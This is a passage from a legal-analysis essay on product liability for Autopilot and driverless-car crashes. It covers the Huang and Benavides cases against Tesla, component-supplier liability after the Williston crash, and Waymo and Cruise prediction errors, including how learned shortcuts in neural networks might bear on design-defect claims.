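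It would also have damaged the claim for failure to warn. A warning that Autopilot could steer into a gore would have told him little he had not already seen, so Tesla could argue that omitting it made no difference. The family could answer that a warning from Tesla might have convinced him that the fault was a general limitation rather than a problem on one or two mornings. The design claim is less vulnerable, because a fault stays in the car whether or not the driver knows about it.

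### The damaged crash cushion

A crash cushion collapses to slow a vehicle gradually before it reaches the concrete behind. On 12 March, a Toyota Prius hit the cushion at the Mountain View site at more than 75 miles per hour, faster than Huang's Tesla. The cushion was working, and the driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the aorta. Eleven days later, Huang hit the same cushion while it was still collapsed. The Almanac reports that the NTSB found he would likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

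The damage to the crash cushion did not cause the collision, but it may well have caused Huang's death. Under tort law, a party whose carelessness makes an injury worse is responsible for the additional harm. If a working cushion would have left Huang with $1 million of injuries, the road authority should not have to pay for that $1 million. It would be hard for Tesla to escape liability by blaming the cushion, since a car that steers at a barrier can foreseeably hit one with poor protection.

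The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not tell Caltrans, the state's transportation department, about the damage to the crash cushion, although its agreements with Caltrans required it to. Caltrans workers found the damage on 20 March. Their supervisor had them put out cones and barricades and looked for a replacement, but storms and staff shortages delayed the work. Caltrans installed the new cushion on 26 March. The Caltrans manual required repair within a week. The NTSB found that crews had repaired this cushion more than twice as often as any other at a left exit in the district, and that it had also been out of order during a fatal crash in 2015.

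A road authority's share of the fault can be large. After a pedestrian died on another California road, a jury put 49 percent of the fault on Caltrans and 51 percent on the motorist, according to Good Times' *Caltrans Liable in Hwy 9 Death*. Caltrans's share of the award was more than $9.4 million.

### Huang v. Tesla

Huang's wife, children and parents sued Tesla and the State of California in April 2019. In *Complaint for Damages*, Fong, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) accused Tesla of negligence, of selling a defective car, and of failing to warn owners or recall the car after the sale. Their main design argument was that the Model X lacked effective automatic emergency braking, which cheaper cars from Subaru, Mazda, Honda and others had offered by the 2015 model year. They could make this argument without saying what the network had learned.

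That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The Williston investigation found that braking systems of that period were designed to avoid rear-ending other vehicles, so a Subaru with such a system might not have braked for a concrete barrier either. The family's lawyers also relied on Tesla's later improvements as evidence of a defect, which California courts allow in strict liability claims but federal courts do not. Tesla later added braking for unidentified objects in the car's path, but Wagman describes this as mainly a way to warn drivers and make impacts less severe. The addition does not establish the complaint's claim that the new features would have entirely prevented Huang's injuries.

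Tesla's defences included comparative fault, misuse and the state of the art, according to Jurimatic's *Sz Huang et al vs Tesla Inc. et al*. Tesla then settled, and Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reports that the filings of 8 April, a day before the trial was due to begin, did not disclose the sum. Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) reports that this appeared to be the first time Tesla had settled a case about its driving software. In September 2026, Tesla settled another case, about an Autopilot crash into a fire truck, just before a jury could hear it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

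After Tesla settled, the trial went ahead against Caltrans alone, but the verdict form still included a question on how to divide the fault among Caltrans, Tesla and Huang. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as grief and companionship, but the claimant can collect all the recoverable financial losses from any one of them. Suppose the family had lost $12 million in income and support and $8 million in companionship, and the jury had assigned 40 percent of the fault to Huang, 35 percent to Tesla and 25 percent to Caltrans. Caltrans would have owed $2 million for companionship and up to $7.2 million for the financial loss, less a credit for part of Tesla's settlement.

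Like Tempe after Uber's settlement, Caltrans now had a reason to blame the company that had settled. The family had spent five years arguing that Tesla's car was defective, but every percentage point of fault the jury assigned to Tesla would reduce what Caltrans owed for lost companionship. Tesla had asked the judge to find that it had settled in good faith, according to minutes of the Santa Clara County Superior Court (2024). In California, such a finding prevents the remaining defendant from suing the settling defendant for a contribution.

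The jury probably never reached the question of how to divide fault. The third question on the verdict form, filed on 28 May 2024, was whether Caltrans had been on notice of the danger long enough to protect against it. The jurors appear to have answered "no," and under the form's instructions, that answer meant they had to stop there.

Much depended on which agency's knowledge of the damage counted. Caltrans workers had found it only three days before Huang's crash, well within the one-week limit for repairs, but the Highway Patrol had known about it for 11 days. *Order Concerning State of California's Demurrer* (Kulkarni, 2020) had allowed the family to sue the state as a whole instead of suing each agency separately. But the question on the form covered only notice to Caltrans. If it had covered notice to the state, the Highway Patrol's failure to pass on the message might have helped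 the family instead of the defence.

If the jurors stopped at the third question, they did not decide whether the cushion caused Huang's death, whether he was negligent, or whether the Model X was as safe as consumers expected. Tesla had already settled, so the jurors did not have to decide what it owed. No jury in the case decided whether following the lines of a gore is a design defect.

### Williston and the component supplier

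No outside supplier of vision software was a defendant in *Huang*, because by 2017 Tesla was using its own. The car in the Williston crash used a camera system from the Israeli company Mobileye. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S on Autopilot at 74 miles per hour when a truck turned left across his path. The car did not detect the truck or brake. The underside of the trailer sheared off the car's roof, and Brown died. Mobileye said its system was not built for crossing traffic.

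The evidence supported Mobileye on this point. Federal regulators surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its automatic braking systems up to the 2016 model year were designed for vehicles crossing the car's path. In track tests, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. The regulators found no defect in the Tesla's braking system or in Autopilot, but their finding would not have bound a court deciding a product liability claim.

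The current Restatement makes a component supplier liable if the component is defective and the defect causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participates in fitting the component into the finished product and the combination is defective. Merely supplying a sound part, or building one to the customer's specification, usually does not make the supplier liable. Otherwise every maker of a sound part would have to check all its customers' designs.

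From what is known, a claim against Mobileye would have been difficult. A system sold to detect vehicles ahead is not defective merely because it misses one coming from the side, provided the supplier made that limitation clear to the buyer. Tesla decided where its customers could use the combined system. The owner's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software treated Brown's highway, which had crossing traffic, as a "preferred roadway" and allowed speeds of up to 90 miles per hour. A claimant could call that choice a design defect even if every component did what its supplier had promised. Mobileye's position would have been worse if its engineers had helped decide which roads Autopilot could operate on.

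A learned shortcut could make the supplier liable more directly. Suppose a company sells a trained lane detector for motorway driving, and the network treats the two sides of a gore as a lane. Gores are common on motorways, so the detector fails at the task it was sold for, and the component itself is defective. If the supplier had told the carmaker to switch the detector off near exits and the carmaker ignored this, the case would be much stronger against the carmaker than against the supplier.

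Liability is harder to divide when both companies train the network. A carmaker may supply recordings from its fleet, while the supplier chooses the network and runs the tests. If the recordings contain too few gores, the supplier can argue that it followed the carmaker's specification, and the carmaker can argue that it relied on the supplier's expertise. This joint work is probably substantial participation, so the supplier could be liable even if a court would not find the detector defective on its own.

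The injured driver can sue the carmaker without first resolving that dispute. A company that sells a finished car is strictly liable for a defective component in it, even if it bought the component from a supplier and could not have found the fault by inspection. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, often under a contract that sets out who bears such losses. The EU's 2024 Directive has its own rules on component makers.

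## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury verdict on design, warnings and the state of the art

The families of Elaine Herzberg and Walter Huang settled, so no jury decided what Uber or Tesla owed them. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death in Key Largo, Florida, and the judgment came to about $243 million. The victims were on foot next to a parked car.

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the agreed facts. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home, with Autopilot on. The cruise control had limited the car to 45 miles per hour because the road was not a highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped his phone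 and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no collision warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car did not record why.

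Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for design defect, failure to warn, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. In June 2025, Judge Bloom sent the design and warning claims to a jury and dismissed the other two.

### Lane markings and steering torque as proxies

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road has two lanes, no central divider, cross traffic, and pedestrians and stopped vehicles along its edges, but McGee could still use Autosteer there. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) explained that the system was not built around maps and depended on clear lane markings that its cameras could follow. In effect, the system used clear lane markings as a proxy for a suitable road. That proxy is reasonable on a motorway, but a country road can also have clear markings and lead to a stop sign.

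The car also used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for the driver's attention. If McGee ignored three warnings to put his hands on the wheel, he got a "strikeout," which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. He got 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes later. In the last 20 seconds before the crash, the car continuously detected his hands on the wheel, even though he was looking for his phone.

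Engineers chose both proxies, so the verdict is not a ruling on a learned shortcut. A trained network probably found the lane lines in the camera images, but the engineers decided that lines were enough to make Autosteer available and that torque would count as attention.

Much of the reasoning would still apply to a trained system. If Tesla had instead trained a network to judge attention from a cabin camera, the network might have learned to treat any driver facing forwards as attentive, including one asleep behind sunglasses. The claimants could then argue, as they did about torque, that the signal would predictably fail to match the driver's attention and that Tesla could have used something better.

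Proving it would be harder, because the claimants would first have to show what the network relied on. The maker would also be less likely to have had notice of the problem, because nobody could warn it about a cue that nobody had noticed. The NTSB was able to call torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement in its report on the Williston crash, well before McGee bought his car, because anyone could examine that proxy.

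One piece of evidence did concern training data. Mary Cummings, the claimants' expert on autonomous systems, cited the Owner's Manual as stating that only barriers on or near highways would be labeled for the vision system to recognise. A network learns to recognise objects from images that people have labeled, so if the labels covered only highways, it might miss barriers elsewhere or might have learned to recognise them partly by the highway around them. Nobody in the case tested whether it relied on the highway in this way. Bloom nonetheless accepted the gap in the labels as a reasonable basis for Cummings's opinion that Autopilot was dangerous on other roads. A claimant may therefore be able to use a gap in training data to argue for a restriction on use without proving exactly what the network learned.

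### The three designs the claimants proposed

Florida does not require a claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design. Its Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that the consumer-expectations test is enough. The *Benavides* claimants still proposed alternatives, which made sense because Tesla's main defence was that nothing better existed.

#### Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads

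The claimants' simplest proposal was geofencing, using the car's location to decide where a feature will work. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, pointed out that the car's navigation system already had the road's class, curvature and speed limit. The car had used such information that night to limit the cruise control to 45 miles per hour. One of Tesla's experts accepted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

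Tesla replied that engineering guidance left the choice of road to the driver, and that a restriction would have taken a safety feature away from careful drivers. Bloom was not persuaded that the driver's judgment had to be the only safeguard. Tesla already blocked Autosteer when the seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open or the speed was above 90 miles per hour.

Tesla's point about careful drivers deserves more weight. If Autopilot prevents more crashes on country roads than it causes, geofencing would lead to more deaths. Tesla complained that the claimants never showed an overall gain in safety. That would be a serious gap in their case under the risk-utility test, but it matters less if jurors ask only what an ordinary consumer would expect.

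#### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera could have detected that McGee was looking down, which the torque sensor could not. But he had already received five audible warnings on that drive, and one more might not have changed much.

Moore's better answer was to make the penalty longer. If each strikeout had disabled Autopilot for a week, the one McGee received earlier on the same drive would have left him without it at the junction. Tesla objected that a week-long penalty would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been locked out that day. Bloom found this criticism persuasive but not a reason to exclude the opinion. Either the penalty would have made McGee behave better, or he would have kept offending and been locked out much more of the time. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension.

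The design in that argument needs only Tesla's existing torque sensor and a few lines of ordinary software, not a camera, so it would have been very hard to call infeasible.

#### Braking for hazards outside the lane

The claimants' third proposal was that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it had detected the Tahoe. There was probably room to stop. At one point, the car registered the stop sign 61 metres ahead, and in the Tesla expert's reconstruction, the Tahoe was about 42 metres beyond the sign. At 62 miles per hour, the car would take 3.7 seconds to cover the total of 103 metres. If it braked hard on a dry road, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 55 metres. Even a driver who took a second and a half to react to an alarm might just have stopped in time.

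Deciding when to brake is difficult. According to Tesla, the detections came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and did not control the car. The car's emergency braking responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If it had also responded to objects beside the road, it would sometimes have braked unnecessarily and caused rear-end collisions. The claimants' experts apparently offered no evidence against this, and neither could name a 2019 car that would have stopped.

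Bloom let the theory go to the jury because the claimants' complaint was precisely that the system was designed not to react. She also thought Tesla's publicity could have shaped what consumers expected. In 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the radar would brake for anything dense, even "an alien spaceship," whether or not the vision system recognised it. When a maker has told the public that its car has an ability, it seems less odd to call the car defective for lacking it, even if no car has that ability.

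### State of the art: what was usual and what was possible

Section 768.1257 of the Florida Statutes requires juries in design cases to consider "the state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" as it stood when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened. The purpose is to stop a jury in 2025 from judging a 2019 car by what cars can do in 2025. Jurors can still find a maker liable even if it kept up with its competitors.

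Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the 2019 model year. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles per hour, because they were too unlike the crash. She admitted the night tests, in which cars approached the side of a Tahoe at about 60 miles per hour. Harrington had left the test cars' driver-assistance features off because he believed McGee had overridden Autopilot, and Bloom left that dispute to the jury. Tesla says the results show that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision.

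That may well be right, but the tests concern only emergency braking. If the car had refused to steer itself on Card Sound Road and McGee had then watched the road, the car would not have needed to brake for the Tahoe. Showing that no other car would have stopped is a good answer to one of the three proposed designs, but it is barely relevant to the other two.

On geofencing and driver-monitoring cameras, Tesla relied on what other manufacturers sold, and it had the better evidence of what was usual in the industry. It counted more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, of which only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing and four had cameras that watched the driver. The claimants' experts said at least two manufacturers had geofencing, but their examples were weak. They named both Cadillac and General Motors, which owns Cadillac, so those two examples were the same system. They also named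 Ford's BlueCruise, which did not launch until 2021.

American courts have long distinguished custom, what an industry usually does, from feasibility, what it could do. The classic case is *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). A man fell out of a motorboat that had hit a stump, and the boat circled back and killed him. His family argued that it should have had a kill switch, which stops the engine when the driver leaves the controls. The Texas Supreme Court allowed the seller to show that such switches were not yet on the market. It said the state of the art covers scientific knowledge, cost and the practicalities of production, not just industry custom. A dissenting judge thought the switch was so simple that only custom could explain its absence.

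On that distinction, the fact that only one of 70 models, a Cadillac, used geofencing is good evidence of custom but almost irrelevant to feasibility. Kill switches were not on the market when Bailey's boat was sold, but geofencing was available in 2019, and Tesla had the maps and software to use it. Tesla answers that the Cadillac needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. That explains why General Motors wanted geofencing but doesn't show that Tesla could not have used it. Bloom held that under Florida law, compliance with industry standards is evidence of a sound design but does not prove it.

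In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held that asbestos makers could be liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have discovered them at the time. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth, the court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. It judged the drug company by the knowledge available when it sold the drug, but required the company to prove that knowledge of the danger had been unavailable. Most American courts now also limit the duty to warn to risks that the maker knew of or could have discovered.

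Tesla could hardly plead ignorance in *Benavides*, because the NTSB had published its criticisms in 2017. If a system had learned a shortcut, though, the maker's main defence might be that no test available at the time would have revealed the cue. Whether that defence worked would depend on how obscure the cue was. A maker today would struggle to argue that reliance on a brake light was undiscoverable, but might succeed in arguing this about a faint pattern of sensor noise. If a court followed *Feldman*, the maker would have to prove that the reliance was undiscoverable, as it must under the EU's development-risk defence.

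### The driver's foot on the accelerator

Tesla's best argument on causation was that McGee, not Autopilot, was driving. He had his foot on the accelerator and a hand on the wheel, and the car had alerted him that it would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Tesla wrote that "no other car in existence would have stopped" while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

The car kept steering itself after McGee pressed the accelerator, however. The two sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal by 20 percent, and that McGee had pressed it no further. They disputed whether the cruise control's braking and the emergency braking were still available, and Bloom left that to the jury. The facts would be much better for Tesla in the crash described in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed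 a 76-year-old woman, and the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

The claimants' experts conceded that people use phones while driving all sorts of cars, and that other drivers run the stop sign at that junction without Autopilot. Cummings also conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

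These admissions are less damaging than they sound, because McGee could have dropped his phone in any car but might not have kept looking for it at 62 miles per hour if he had needed to steer. Moore reasoned that a driver without Autopilot has to attend to the wheel or drift out of the lane, and McGee testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot." Nobody can know for sure what McGee would have done without Autopilot, but a civil claim does not require certainty on this point.

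Bloom also rejected the idea that McGee's carelessness must have been the only cause. Florida law allows an injury to have several proximate causes, as long as each was a substantial factor. Tesla had received official warnings that drivers were relying too heavily on Autopilot, so it was foreseeable that a driver would do so.

For a learned controller, the dispute about the pedal would matter even more. Suppose a braking network relies on a spurious cue, but the driver was pressing the accelerator, which disconnects the network from the brakes. The network's reliance on that cue then cannot be a but-for cause of the crash, however badly the network performs in a replay. The expert would have to establish from the logs which part of the system was in control before studying what that part had learned.

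### Warnings and obvious danger

A maker need not warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom thought this described the danger too broadly. She asked whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and held that reasonable people could disagree.

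Whether drivers need a warning depends almost entirely on how the danger is described. Few jurors would say that drivers need a warning about rummaging on the floor at 62 miles per hour, but many might accept that they need one about the limits of something called Autopilot. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

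McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for it, and that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights. But he also believed that it would stop for a parked car. So he knew the car could run the stop sign, but perhaps did not realize it could hit someone beyond it.

The manual described that danger quite well. It said that above 50 miles per hour the cruise control might not brake for a vehicle only partly in the lane, and that Autosteer was not for places where pedestrians might be present. But McGee had never read it. Under Florida law, a badly worded warning cannot have caused an injury if the user did not read it, unless the maker is to blame for their not reading it. The claim survived because Cummings testified that the manual, available only electronically, was hard to find on the car's touchscreen.

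Tesla can reasonably reply that McGee had not read the printed manuals for his other cars either. If so, a printed manual for the Tesla would probably have made no difference.

McGee did see the messages on the screen. They told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions and not as warnings. Tesla points out that McGee received one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds before the crash. The alert that the car would not brake came about 66 seconds before the crash, and he got no others until Autopilot shut itself off. Stronger wording seems unlikely to have changed the behaviour of a man with 23 strikeouts, so the warning claim looks like the weaker half of the claimants' case.

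Florida courts let bystanders sue when a maker fails to warn the person using its product, so it did not matter that Benavides Leon and Angulo would never have read a warning. The child hit by the delivery van in the earlier example could likewise sue in Florida over what the maker failed to tell the delivery company.

A maker would find it difficult to call a learned shortcut an obvious danger, because a driver who can work out that a torque sensor does not monitor his eyes still cannot work out that a network brakes only when some irrelevant light is on. The maker's better defence would be that it did not know about the shortcut either. A maker that did know would also struggle to write a useful warning, because drivers cannot easily act on a warning that the car may misjudge roads with certain patterns of shadow.

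### The two claims that Bloom dismissed

The claimants also argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. They admitted they had no evidence that McGee's car departed from its intended design. They asked the judge to wait because the technology was new and experts had not settled how to classify such mistakes.

Judge Bloom called the argument "specious," and nobody suggested that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from anyone else's. The ruling is a setback for Herbosch's proposal to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, though not a severe one, because the claimants offered no evidence about how Tesla trained its systems and Bloom dealt with the point in a paragraph.

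The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The jury still heard the statements as evidence of what consumers expected from the car, so the dismissal weakened the claimants' case less than it might seem.

### How the jury arrived at $243 million

The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, a total of $129 million. It put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, so Tesla's share was $19.47 million for the family and $23.1 million for Angulo, or $42.57 million in all. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

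McGee was not a party to the trial, and the claimants could not collect his $86.43 million share from Tesla. If Tesla had employed him, as Uber employed the driver in the Tempe crash, it would probably have owed his share too.

Tesla argues that the jury should have put nearly all the fault on McGee. The split is hard to test because no formula converts a dropped phone and a missing geofence into percentages of fault. Each percentage point changes the compensation Tesla owes by $1.29 million, and could change punitive damages by three times as much, depending on how the courts read Florida's cap.

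### Why the punitive damages are the weakest part of the verdict

Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases about car design, the maker must have shown a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom allowed the claim because the NTSB had recommended limiting such systems to suitable roads and Tesla had not done so, although it could have.

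In February 2025, by contrast, a Florida appeals court had refused to let the claimant in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot suit, seek punitive damages, because the features were state of the art and met all industry standards. It said that Tesla could not be punished for failing to provide technology that did not exist and that it had not advertised. Bloom distinguished the case because its record was less developed and contained no evidence of what Tesla knew or what other manufacturers could do. Tesla answers that the trial removed much of that difference, because Bloom later limited how the claimants could use the NTSB report and Musk's statements.

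Industry custom is a much better defence here than it was on design. A jury can reasonably find a design defective even if the whole industry used it, but it is harder to say that a company behaved almost criminally by doing what dozens of others did. The NTSB sent its recommendation to six carmakers, and most of the industry had not adopted geofencing by 2019. But Tesla had its own records of McGee's 23 strikeouts and let him keep restarting the system.

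Tesla also disputes the amount of the punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation awarded to each claimant, which Tesla says means three times its own share. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the $200 million award. Tesla also argues that when compensation is already large, the US Constitution bars punitive damages that exceed it. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome if its share of the compensation stayed the same.

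| Outcome on punitive damages | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Constitutional limit of one to one | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |

Tesla supports its reading of the cap with the example of a defendant that is 1 percent responsible for a $300,000 loss. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages, which does look excessive. One could answer that punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and that someone else's carelessness does not make that behavior any better.

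Tesla also wants the compensation cut to $69 million before the division of fault. It says the jury gave Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. As far as is known, that court had not decided the appeal (No. 26-10858) by early December 2026.

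Several outsiders have filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined them on 9 July, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek. The three states asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They mainly argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had stalled in committee in March.

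The argument about innovation has some merit, because almost any safety feature makes a few drivers careless, and a maker that had to pay for all their crashes might leave the feature out. But the claimants were not asking for less driver assistance in general. They told Bloom they did not expect a perfect car, only "a far less deadly one." A verdict that penalises a missing geofence gives makers a reason to add one, and General Motors had already sold driver assistance with geofencing.

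Tesla may have a better chance with narrower arguments. It contends that the verdict does not show which theory the jury accepted, and that the court must order a new trial if the evidence was insufficient on any one of them. On that view, the weakness of the warning claim or the braking theory could undo a verdict that the jury might have reached on geofencing alone. The uncertainty about which theory the jury accepted also means that nobody can cite *Benavides* as a finding that torque sensing is defective.

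Tesla's other main complaint is about evidence of how it handled the crash data, which the claimants told the jury it had hidden. Bloom had found no bad faith and ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants argue in closing that it showed consciousness of guilt. Tesla quotes Cummings as telling the press afterwards that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. If so, part of the $200 million may have been punishment for the alleged cover-up rather than for the design of the car.

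### Other Autopilot cases

The people injured in the two jury trials Tesla won in 2023 were using the cars themselves. A jury can more easily fault a driver than a bystander for not watching the road.

Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported that Tesla settled an Autopilot death case in September 2026. The *Benavides* judgment was then on appeal, and Tesla had an obvious reason not to risk a second one like it. Each settlement gives the Eleventh Circuit's eventual ruling more influence over the value of the remaining claims.

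## Waymo's collision with a towed pickup, 2023: no driver, and a duty after release

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver to share the fault, unlike the car in *Benavides*, whose driver the jury found two-thirds at fault. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo taxis in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other.

Waymo described two collisions with the same towed pickup to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a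 second Waymo hit the pickup too. Both impacts were at low relative speed, neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

### Why a vehicle usually goes where it faces

Wheels roll in the direction they point and resist sliding sideways. A car's rear wheels line up with its body, so the car moves roughly in the direction it faces. Engineers express this in the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. If the car moves at speed v and its body makes an angle ψ with the road, its speed is v cos ψ along the road and v sin ψ across it. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) reports that the model almost perfectly described the vehicle paths in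 one dataset of recorded traffic.

The model fails when a vehicle skids. *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle* (2025) states that it also assumes the rear wheels do not steer. The Phoenix pickup did not fit that assumption. It was travelling backwards, so its front wheels were at the rear, and they were turned well to one side. The pickup therefore rolled at a steady angle and never swung into line behind the tow truck.

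Suppose a vehicle moves straight down the road at 10 metres per second with its body turned 20 degrees to one side. The model predicts a sideways speed of 10 × sin 20°, or 3.4 metres per second, so after one second its predicted position is wrong by almost the width of a lane. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted, but an error like this could have made an obstructed lane look as if it was about to clear.

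### Cruise's collision with an articulated bus

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 miles per hour. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

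The car was right to predict that the rear of the bus would follow the front. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, its mistake was reacting to the predicted actions of a section it could no longer see instead of the actual actions of the section it could see. Something similar probably happened in Phoenix, where the pickup's actual path was a better guide to where it was going than its angle.

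### How much of the prediction was learned

Neither company has said how much of the faulty prediction was learned. Waymo's recall form has a space for the cause, but Waymo did not give one.

Waymo has developed trained networks for this task, including VectorNet (Waymo, 2020) and *MultiPath++* (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021). MultiPath++ receives each road user's recent positions, speed, size, type and heading, and it rotates the coordinates so that the vehicle always faces east. If the Phoenix cars used a similar network, their reliance on heading was partly programmed and partly learned. Engineers would have made heading the frame of reference, and the network would have learned how much weight to give it from traffic in which nearly every vehicle goes where it faces.

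Heading, the direction a vehicle's body points, is a borderline case of a spurious cue. It normally predicts the vehicle's motion because it matches the direction in which the wheels roll, and that match results from how cars are built, not from coincidence.

Cruise also used machine learning for prediction, according to a talk description published by MLconf. According to the description, a single written rule, that cars follow their lanes, would be correct most of the time, and the difficulty lies in rare events. But in Cruise's account of the bus, the software recognised that the vehicle could bend and treated its two sections as moving together, which sounds more like a model that engineers wrote.

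An expert could test the Phoenix software by replaying the stored data with the pickup rotated to sit straight behind the tow truck. *CausalAgents* (2022) used a related test, deleting road users that should not affect a prediction. Several trained networks, including MultiPath++, changed their predictions anyway. More training data reduced these changes, as did training on scenes with the irrelevant road users removed.

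### Who is left to pay

If someone had been hurt in Phoenix, Waymo would have been the obvious defendant. It developed the driving system and owned and operated all 444 affected cars, so it had no customer or safety operator to blame.

Waymo could still have blamed the tow truck's driver, who it said was towing the pickup improperly. Suppose a passenger had lost $1 million and a jury had put 30 percent of the fault on that driver. Under Arizona's rule of separate shares, Waymo would have owed $700,000, and the passenger would have had to seek the rest from the driver or the towing company.

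The maker and the deployer can also be separate companies. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* reports that riders in Austin and Atlanta hail Waymo's cars through Uber's app. Waymo's software still does the driving, so a claim against Uber would mostly concern Uber's own carelessness, such as continuing to send riders a car it knew had a dangerous fault. Many states require a business that carries passengers for a fee to take more than ordinary care, but it is much less clear whether that applies to the company with the app when another company owns and drives the car.

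### Judging the car as a product

The case for treating a driverless car as a product is that the whole fleet shares one design, and product law is meant for dangers shared in this way. Two copies of the same software can easily make the same unusual mistake about the same pickup a few minutes apart, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do.

It also lets a court consider the design as a whole. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure would matter if the proposed alternative might make the cars worse at something else, but it would not excuse a flaw Waymo could have fixed cheaply.

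A claimant's first obstacle, as with Uber's prototype, is that strict liability may not apply. Waymo told NHTSA it had never sold the cars or offered them for sale, and a taxi company supplies rides rather than cars.

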